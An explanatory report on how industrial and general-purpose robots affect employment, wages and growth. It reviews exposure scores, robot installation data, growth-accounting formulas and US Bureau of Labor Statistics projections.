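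American factories also seem to have had too few robots to explain most of the decline in factory work. They now have roughly 400,000. At 3.3 jobs lost per robot, that comes to about 1.3 million jobs, while manufacturing employment has fallen by nearly 7 million since 1979. Even if all 1.3 million had been factory jobs, robots would explain only about a fifth of the decline.

Robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of work today. That figure leaves out work that robots took over long ago, such as much of the welding in car factories, so it doesn't support the same argument.

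A stronger test would check whether an occupation declined only after robots became able to do its tasks. If packing jobs were disappearing ten years before any robot could pack, robots couldn't have caused the early part of the decline. Researchers could also compare packing jobs in countries that adopted robots at different times, because packers' tasks would be much the same in each country.

### Have exposure scores predicted well?

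Offshoring is a useful comparison because enough time has passed to check an early forecast. In 2009 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that between 22% and 29% of American jobs could be moved abroad within a decade or two. He scored occupations largely on whether the work had to happen in a particular place and whether it could be delivered from a distance. Adam Ozimek revisited the forecast in 2019. Most of the vulnerable jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later, according to Anthropic's summary in its earlier study of language models.

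It was a mistake to treat the share of jobs that could move offshore as a forecast of how many would disappear. Blinder's scores may have been right about which jobs could move, since millions of people worked away from the office during the pandemic. But firms also had to want to move the work, and many found that distance made it harder to supervise people or keep customers happy. The growth in these jobs doesn't prove that offshoring had no effect, because they might have grown faster without it.

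Exposure scores also have to predict better than the simple forecast that an occupation will keep growing or shrinking as it has in the past. The US government's occupational projections usually get the direction of change right, but according to Anthropic's earlier study, they have added little predictive value beyond that forecast.

Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation have had a more recent test. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared them with changes in US employment from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and both groups did worse than low-risk occupations. These are some of the high-risk physical jobs:

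| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Employment, 2019–24 | Wages, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 93% | +28% | +26% |
| Computer-controlled tool operators | 86% | +17% | +23% |
| Roofers | 90% | +5% | +25% |
| Packaging and filling machine operators | 98% | −2% | +30% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | −8% | +36% |
| Machine feeders | 93% | −26% | +30% |

Industrial truck operators, who include forklift drivers, and machine feeders, who load and unload machines, have the same score, but employment grew by more than a quarter among truck operators and fell by about a quarter among machine feeders. One likely reason is the growth of online shopping, which filled warehouses with goods to move. The score measures only technical feasibility, so it doesn't account for demand. Wages rose in all six jobs, but most of the increase only kept up with consumer prices,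 which rose by about 23% over the same period.

The averages are weaker evidence than they look. Broady and colleagues could test only 70 of Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations, all from lists of the jobs most and least suited to an AI chatbot. The high-risk average also counts each occupation equally, however many people work in it, and includes fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131%. Without them, the average fall in high-risk occupations would be about 6%, the same as in the moderate-risk group.

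The period also begins just before the pandemic, which disrupted restaurants and travel for reasons unrelated to machines. These results support using exposure scores to choose which occupations to watch, but not to calculate expected job losses.

### Why many factories have few robots

Suzanne Berger and Benjamin Armstrong of MIT interviewed managers at several dozen American manufacturers, many of them small or medium-sized. In *The Puzzle of the Missing Robots* (2022), they report that most of the smaller firms had few robots or none. This agrees with a Census Bureau survey in which about 2% of all American firms, and 9% of manufacturers, said they used robots.

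The smaller manufacturers often made many different parts in small batches, which spread the cost of setting up and integrating a robot over few items. Many of these firms also had nobody who could program or repair a robot, and they were reluctant to buy one for a single contract that the customer might not renew.

Berger and Armstrong found in their interviews that firms usually bought equipment one piece at a time, to take on new work or improve quality, and seldom laid people off as a result. Managers may not want to tell a visiting researcher about layoffs, so the interviews are better evidence about why firms don't buy robots than about what happens when they do. Having fewer robots doesn't always make jobs safer, since in Spain the firms that didn't adopt robots lost workers, rather than those that did.

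### Where employers are installing robots now

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, but the total grew by only about 410,000, so roughly a third of the new robots must have replaced old ones.

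| | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| World | More than 600,000 | +11% |
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | Nearly 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% |

The country figures also come from the federation. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) gives the Chinese figures, and Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the same data gives the others. China installed 59% of the world total. Installations in the European Union fell by 11%, according to Popa's *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (2026).

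If each of the new American robots reduced employment by 3.3 jobs, as Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate, the total loss would be about 127,000 jobs, or less than 0.1% of US employment. The real number would probably be lower, because a robot that replaces an older robot doesn't take over new work. A loss of this size would be hard to see in national figures, since far more Americans change jobs every month. The losses could still be serious for a town that received several hundred of the robots.

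Warehouses are harder to follow because the federation's industrial total leaves out most of their robots. Amazon said in 2025 that it had deployed a million robots, mostly machines that carry shelves or carts. Palihapitiya (2026), in *Physical AI*, an investor's newsletter, repeats Amazon's statement that its next-generation robotic warehouse needs 30% more people in some roles. That doesn't show whether total employment rises or falls. For example, a warehouse with 2,000 workers, including 200 technicians, could add 60 technicians and cut 560 other jobs, leaving 1,500 workers.

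In October 2025 the New York Times reported, citing internal Amazon documents, that a heavily automated warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, had about a quarter fewer workers than it would have needed without the automation. The documents also described a hope of avoiding more than 600,000 hires by 2033. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and didn't represent its overall hiring plans.

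Robots can reduce hiring without causing layoffs. If Amazon doubles its sales and keeps the same number of workers, employment statistics will show no loss, although without robots the company might have hired hundreds of thousands of people. As in Germany, the people affected would mostly be those looking for their first job in the industry.

National employment figures can't yet show much about how driverless vehicles affect jobs, because human drivers still do almost all paid driving. Comparing taxi drivers' earnings in cities that got driverless taxis early with earnings in similar cities that got them later would be more useful. Researchers would have to include self-employed drivers, who don't appear in ordinary payroll data.

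### Would more general robots have the same effects?

Nearly all the robots in these studies did narrow, repetitive work in factories. In China, 72% of the robots installed in 2025 went to the electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries. Most of what economists know about how robots affect jobs therefore comes from machines that repeat the same few movements in places engineers have arranged for them.

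Robots that can do a wider range of work could have worse effects on employment. In Germany, service jobs made up for the losses in manufacturing partly because factory robots couldn't cook, clean or care for people. If robots could also do much of that work, young people who weren't hired by car factories would have fewer alternatives. Adoption could also be much faster. The United States took about 14 years to add one robot per thousand workers, which gave many areas time to adjust through retirement and slower hiring.

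But general robots might spread the gains more widely. Large firms with long production runs benefited more from factory robots and took orders from smaller competitors. A robot that a 20-person workshop could teach a new task in an afternoon would help the kind of manufacturer in which Berger and Armstrong found few robots. Some of these workshops might then keep orders and workers they would otherwise lose to larger factories.

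## How do forecasts of growth, wages and employment use these estimates?

Economists can forecast output from a share of tasks with one multiplication. If robots took over the 34% of working hours that they can technically do, and cut the cost of that work by 30%, the American economy would produce about 6% more. If they took over only the 0.3% where they already compete on cost, it would produce about 0.05% more. More elaborate forecasts differ far more widely, mainly because they make different assumptions about how well an economy can manage without more of the work that robots can't do. The official US employment projections barely use these shares.

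### Multiplying the share by the saving

Daron Acemoglu, who also co-wrote the best-known study of robots and American jobs, applied this method to AI in a paper he first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. When part of an economy becomes slightly cheaper to run, productivity rises by roughly that part's share of all costs times the saving. For robots, this gives:

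$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} \approx s_L \times m \times \kappa$$

Here $Y$ is output, $s_L$ is labour's share of all costs, $m$ is the share of labour costs that goes on the tasks robots take over, and $\kappa$ is the average saving on those tasks. If labour is 60% of costs and robots save 30% on the tasks they take over, then $m$ = 34% gives 0.60 × 0.34 × 0.30 = 6.1%, and $m$ = 0.3% gives 0.05%.

Acemoglu's own inputs for AI were lower than the 34%. He assumed that about 20% of tasks were exposed to AI and that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within ten years, a figure he took from the MIT study of computer vision. That comes to 4.6% of all tasks, from which he estimated a productivity gain of at most 0.66% over the decade.

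The table changes one input at a time, starting from the 34% case.

| Change | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| None | 6.1% |
| Robots save 50% | 10.2% |
| Robots save 10% | 2.0% |
| Labour is 50% of costs | 5.1% |
| Hours that robots take over are paid 20% less than average | 4.9% |
| Robots take over 11% of hours, because employers don't build special spaces for them | 2.0% |
| Robots take over 0.3% of hours | 0.05% |

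The task share matters most, and the choice of which share to use depends largely on cost. The formula requires a share of wages, but Anthropic's 34% is a share of hours. The fifth row accounts for this difference, which matters because the workers most exposed to robots earn less than average.

All these gains are one-off. If the 6.1% gain were spread over 20 years, it would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth during that period and nothing afterwards. Firms might also respond to higher productivity by adding buildings and equipment. In a standard growth model, that would eventually raise the gain from 6.1% to about 10%.

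Robots still cost more than people for nearly all of the 34%, so the 6.1% forecast assumes that robots have become much cheaper. The 0.3% case describes the present, but the assumed 30% saving is probably too high, because a robot that has only just become cheaper than a worker saves almost nothing.

A more consistent forecast uses Anthropic's projection that robots will be cost-competitive for 10% of work in 40 years. With a 30% saving on that work, the gain would be 1.8%, or less than 0.05 percentage points a year. A saving of that size is plausible. Once robot costs have fallen by 70%, employers would save 70% on tasks where a robot now costs the same as a person, and nothing on tasks where it now costs 3.3 times as much. If the tasks were spread evenly between those limits, the average saving would be 35%. It would probably be somewhat lower, because 최's figure of 0.8% after a 20% price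 fall suggests that most of the tasks are closer to the upper cost limit.

The formula also assumes that workers replaced by robots find other work that is just as productive. If they stay unemployed, employers still save money, but the country produces the same amount with fewer people working.

Critics object more to what the method leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important ones, such as faster research. It suggests that productivity growth could double just from more fields of science being able to advance by using computing power. The objection also applies to some robots, such as a laboratory robot that runs experiments overnight. The formula counts the technician's wages the robot saves but not the value of an earlier discovery. The omission hardly matters for a robot that packs boxes. The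 critique is right that the calculation is limited in scope, but it presents the doubling as a possibility, not an estimate.

### When the leftover work sets the limit

Multiplying the share of work that robots automate by the cost saving on that work gives a good estimate when the changes are small. For large changes, the result depends on whether people can use more of what robots do without also needing more of what robots can't do.

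Suppose a hotel cleaner spends 30 minutes on each room, and a robot takes over vacuuming and carrying linen, which account for 10 of those minutes. The cleaner can now finish three rooms an hour instead of two. Improving the robot at those two tasks won't raise that number further, because each room still needs 20 minutes of the cleaner's time. Economists call such tasks complements, and the remaining work is a bottleneck.

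They measure how easily one task can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0$ tasks must be done in fixed proportions, as in the hotel room. Above 1, people switch readily towards whatever becomes cheap. Suppose robots do a share $s$ of the work and the cost of that work falls to a fraction $c$ of what it was. If labour is the only input, including the labour of building and running the robots, output is multiplied by:

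$$\left(1 - s + s\,c^{\,1-\sigma}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma - 1}}$$

At $\sigma = 1$ the expression becomes $c^{-s}$. With $s$ at 34%, output rises as follows:

| Fall in the cost of the robots' tasks | Fixed proportions ($\sigma = 0$) | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +11% | +13% | +15% |
| 90% | +44% | +119% | +306% |
| 99% | +51% | +379% | +3,366% |

These figures are higher than the earlier 6.1% partly because labour now makes up all costs instead of 60%. The ease of substitution barely affects the result at a 30% saving, but at 99% it matters more than anything else. A forecast that used the correct task share could then still be wrong about output by a factor of more than 20.

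The elasticity also determines who benefits. In the bottom row, tasks that robots can't do rise from 66% of spending to more than 99% if proportions are fixed, but fall to 2% if $\sigma$ is 2. In the fixed-proportions case, people who do the remaining work could earn much more. If the work takes years to learn, as nursing does, most of the gain would at first go to those already trained. If anyone can learn it in a week, former packers and drivers would compete for it, and the gain would be shared among more people.

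The elasticity of substitution varies across the economy. It is close to zero between the tasks of cleaning a hotel room, since extra vacuuming can't make up for an unmade bed. It is higher between the goods and services a household buys. If robots made new washing machines very cheap, people would replace broken ones instead of paying a repairer, and the difficulty of automating repair would matter less.

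### Moravec's paradox in a growth model

In 2025 the economist Pascual Restrepo published a growth model of the extreme case, in which AI can do any human task given enough computing power. A task is a bottleneck in his model if output can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it or its value keeps rising. Machines eventually take over all the bottlenecks. Wages then settle at the cost of the computing power that would do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. That share can fall without workers becoming poorer if the rest of the economy grows much faster than their pay.

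Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one assumption. Restrepo gives all tasks similar automation costs, while Bara separates cognitive from physical tasks and lets the physical ones need far more computing power. The amount of a task $\omega$ that gets done is:

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

$L$ is hours of human work, $Q$ is computing power, and $\alpha$ is the computing power needed to replace one hour of that work. If $\alpha$ is infinite for a task, only people can do it.

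Bara then combines cognitive output $X_c$ and physical output $X_p$ with an elasticity of 1:

$$Y = X_c^{\,1-\beta}\,X_p^{\,\beta}$$

If machines do all the cognitive work and people are still needed for an essential physical task, labour's share of income settles at $\beta$, the weight on physical work. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and computing power grows by 20% a year, output grows by about 10% a year even if the number of workers stays the same. Wages grow at the same rate because labour's share of income stays at half.

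This combination of fast growth and rising wages depends on the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive work being exactly 1. If the two were harder to substitute for each other, output would approach a ceiling and labour would end up with nearly all the income. If they were easier to substitute, labour's share would go to zero even though people still did all the physical work. The elasticity therefore matters at least as much as Moravec's paradox.

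Bara also gives a numerical example with one cognitive task and one physical task, in which replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as replacing an hour of cognitive work. Labour's share starts at 100%, drops to 50% after about 11.5 years, when machines can do the cognitive task, and reaches zero after about 92 years, when they can do the physical one.

Those dates shouldn't be used as forecasts. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10²² operations per second, but the example treats this as the total for a year, which has about 32 million seconds. Correcting this cuts the time until machines could do the physical task from 92 years to about six. The example also assumes only 500,000 full-time workers. Raising that to 160 million, roughly the number in the United States, lengthens the corrected time to about 35 years. These changes don't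 affect the mathematical result about labour's share, but the model leaves out robot bodies, which employers would have to buy, install and maintain however cheap computing became.

### An economy that builds only robots and chips

Bottlenecks matter less if an economy can stop doing the work that is hard to automate. A country that mainly wanted more robots and computer chips would need steel, electricity and factories, but not waiters, babysitters or teachers.

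One calculation published in 2026 uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate what work such an economy would need. The author assumes that AI can already do any job that people do remotely. The result is an economy made up largely of construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry. Its tasks, sorted with the help of O*NET, fall into these groups:

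| Kind of task | Share | What would replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Not needed, or possible from a distance | Just over half | AI software, where the task is needed at all |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | Sensors and an AI at the controls |
| Perception, such as reading gauges and measuring parts | 8% | Fixed instruments, or drones that carry them |
| Movement and dexterity | 33% | Robots |

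Factory jobs account for half of the manual work in the last row, field work such as construction for 32%, and maintenance and repair jobs for 18%. These are about 17%, 11% and 6% of all the tasks.

Factory work should be the easiest to automate, and repair work the hardest. Construction comes in between, because much of the remaining handwork is coarse and involves large pieces. Designers could make repair easier by building equipment from modules that a robot can pull out and replace, so that the repair itself happens on a bench. The author guesses that today's machines could do all but a few per cent of tasks if a capable AI controlled them. The hardest tasks would be routing flexible cables and working by feel where no camera can see.

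The hotel-room arithmetic shows why that guess matters. If people still had to do 66% of the work, in fixed proportions, output could grow by at most half. If they had to do only 3%, the same number of workers could support an economy 33 times as large. People whose work was no longer needed could also move into the remaining jobs. This is why the same bottleneck idea leads some economists to expect modest gains and others to expect explosive growth.

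The evidence for "a few per cent" is thin. For construction, the author says a rigorous answer would require grading every task, from already demonstrated to truly hard, and looking for a different building method wherever a task was hard, but nobody did that grading for this calculation. If the leftover work were 10% instead of 3%, the limit would be a tenfold expansion. Anthropic's ratings of existing robots suggest a similar figure. If robots couldn't do 26% of the manual third, about 9% of all tasks would be left.

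The breakdown has other weaknesses. It weights activities by the number of people who do them, not by measured hours. More robots and chips also don't directly make anyone better off, so at some point people would want the extra capacity to provide meals, homes and care, and the difficult service work would matter again. Still, the breakdown shows that heavy industry could expand a long way before anyone had to automate nursing.

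This forecast depends on how much work is left over and how fast factories can produce robots. It doesn't use the 34% figure, because it assumes AI much more capable than today's.

### From hours saved to jobs

A forecast of employment also has to turn the hours saved into jobs. For a single occupation, the basic relation is:

$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = (1 - a)(1 + g)$$

$L_0$ and $L_1$ are employment before and after, $a$ is the share of working time that machines save on each unit of output, and $g$ is the growth in output.

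Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, gives the example of a plumbing repair. Software can answer the customer's enquiry, suggest causes of the leak, prepare the quote and book the visit, but someone still has to enter an unfamiliar building, reach the pipe and repair it safely. If office work takes up 10 hours of a plumber's 40-hour week and software takes over all of it, $a$ is 25% and the firm needs 33% more repairs to keep everyone busy. If a firm with 40 plumbers gets only 10% more repairs, it would need 33 of them. A plumber who works alone has no staff to cut, and would probably take on more jobs or finish earlier.

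Lower prices can bring in some of the extra work. If robots saved a third of the labour in cleaning hotel rooms, hotels would need to sell 50% more room nights to employ as many cleaners as before. If the saving let them cut prices by 15%, sales would have to rise by roughly 2.5% for each successive 1% cut. One hotel might manage that by attracting its competitors' guests, but the whole industry would find it much harder.

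Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to robots. In its projections for 2024 to 2034, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected offshore wind farms to create more work for commercial divers, while underwater robots limited the growth in divers' jobs. A robot score for diving would reflect only the effect of the robots, not the added demand from wind farms.

New technology also creates tasks, some of them physical. The Bureau expects employment of electricians to grow by 9% between 2025 and 2035, partly because AI and data centres need so much electricity, as Nordqvist reports. That is 75,900 additional jobs. The Bureau projects faster growth for solar panel installers (36.5%) and wind turbine technicians (29.5%), but these two occupations together would add fewer than 15,000 jobs.

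Wages depend on the same things, and on how many people compete for the remaining work. The cost of a robot also limits what employers will pay for a task it can do. In the earlier cost illustration, a robot that ran 5,000 hours a year cost $24 for each hour of human work it replaced. The median American hand packer earns $36,280 a year, or about $17 an hour. The robot would limit packers' pay only if benefits and payroll taxes cost the employer another $7 an hour. If the robot's cost fell to $12 an hour, packers would have to accept lower pay, do something the robot can't, or find other work.

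### How the official projections treat manual jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published new employment projections in August 2026, along with a classification of occupations by exposure to AI. The classification does not measure exposure to robots, though readers could easily assume it does.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five outside sources. Three estimate how well AI could help with an occupation's work, and two match recorded use of Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to work activities. The Bureau ranked the occupations within each source, then took each occupation's median rank across the three estimates and, separately, across the two usage sources. A clustering program then sorted 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure.

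Most of the sources cover only language models, and the three theoretical ones assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023. Firefighters, dental hygienists and housekeeping cleaners are all in the low group. For a cleaner, this means that chatbots can't do much of the job, but it doesn't show whether a robot could.

The categories are based on ranks, so they cannot be used as a share in the growth formula. The Bureau also warns that its sources treat the tasks in an occupation as independent, ignoring bottlenecks and complementary tasks. It rules out using the categories to forecast jobs or wages, and its own projections can differ in direction for occupations in the same category. TechInformed notes that web developers and customer service representatives are both in the very high group, yet the Bureau expects employment to rise by nearly 4% for developers and fall by 5% for representatives.

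The projections themselves cover every kind of work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), total employment will grow by 3.5% from 2025 to 2035, compared with 10.9% over the previous ten years. Office and administrative jobs will fall by 4.0%, while production jobs, the category that includes most factory work, will fall by only 0.4%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hand Laborers and Material Movers* gives projections and reasons for some of the jobs that robot makers most want to automate:

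| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Change by 2035 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockers and order fillers | 2,804,300 | +9% | More online orders to prepare |
| Freight and stock labourers | 2,940,300 | +2% | Needed in many industries, though some warehouses have faster conveyors and sorting systems |
| Refuse collectors | 156,400 | +2% | More rubbish, partly offset by automation and better routes |
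| Hand packers | 555,500 | −5% | Packaging technology and self-checkout in shops |
| Machine feeders | 41,800 | −13% | Equipment that loads materials itself |

Hand packing is one of the few jobs that robots can do cheaply enough, yet the Bureau expects 95% of these jobs to remain in 2035. The estimate and the forecast could both be right if employers adopt robots slowly.

Jobs in which robots can do little are mostly projected to grow. The Bureau projects 4.2% more general maintenance and repair workers. Nordqvist reports that the Bureau also projects 7% more plumbers and 18% more home care aides, with the rise in aides due mainly to an ageing population. But there is no sign that the Bureau based these figures on what robots can't do.

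When its analysts do account for robots, they consider each occupation separately. In the previous edition, they recorded some effects as a productivity change, where fewer workers can produce the same amount. They expected robots that work alongside people to raise productivity among aircraft and engine assemblers, and welding robots to raise it among shipyard welders. They recorded other effects as a substitution of capital for labour. For instance, they expected robots and other machines to arrange, cut and sew clothes in place of sewing machine operators. The analysts can apply either label without estimating the share of tasks that robots can do.

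Two general assumptions affect the totals more than any of these adjustments. The Bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, because occupations have usually changed gradually. It also assumes full employment in 2035, so total employment depends on the size of the labour force. If robots raised productivity equally in every industry, the projection would show higher output and the same number of jobs.

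The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections can't predict mass unemployment caused by robots, because the method rules it out, but they can show work moving from one occupation to another. The Bureau says its methods probably wouldn't give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster than in the past. It adjusts for new technology only when the evidence is convincing. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, most of the changes it has made for AI concern computing, the arts, business administration and law.

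### How many robots would it take?

If the historical pace is wrong, the speed of adoption becomes the most important input, and it depends partly on manufacturing. On the *Laborers and Movers* page of the forecasting website Metaculus, forecasters consider how employment in this group will change by 2027, 2030 and 2035. One forecaster, Ľuboš Saloky, regards humanoids as still experimental because they are slow, expensive and clumsy, but thinks their potential is almost unlimited once the technology matures. Another, Yann Riviere, points out that eliminating seven million jobs would take a great many robots, however capable they were.

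A rough calculation supports Riviere. The United States has 6.9 million hand labourers and material movers. If it takes two humanoids to match one person, as JPMorgan estimates, replacing all these workers would require about 14 million robots. The industry shipped roughly 13,000 in 2025.

| Yearly growth in shipments | Humanoids built, 2026–35 | Workers they could match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 million | 1.1 million |
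| 100% | 27 million | 13 million |

These totals don't subtract robots that wear out, and they cover every country and every kind of work. But if American warehouses bought all the robots, even the slower rate would be enough to replace 1.1 million workers. That would turn the Bureau's projected 4% rise for this group into a fall of about 12%, unless cheaper handling brought in more goods to move. If better software let one humanoid match one person, the same 2.2 million robots could do the work of twice as many people.
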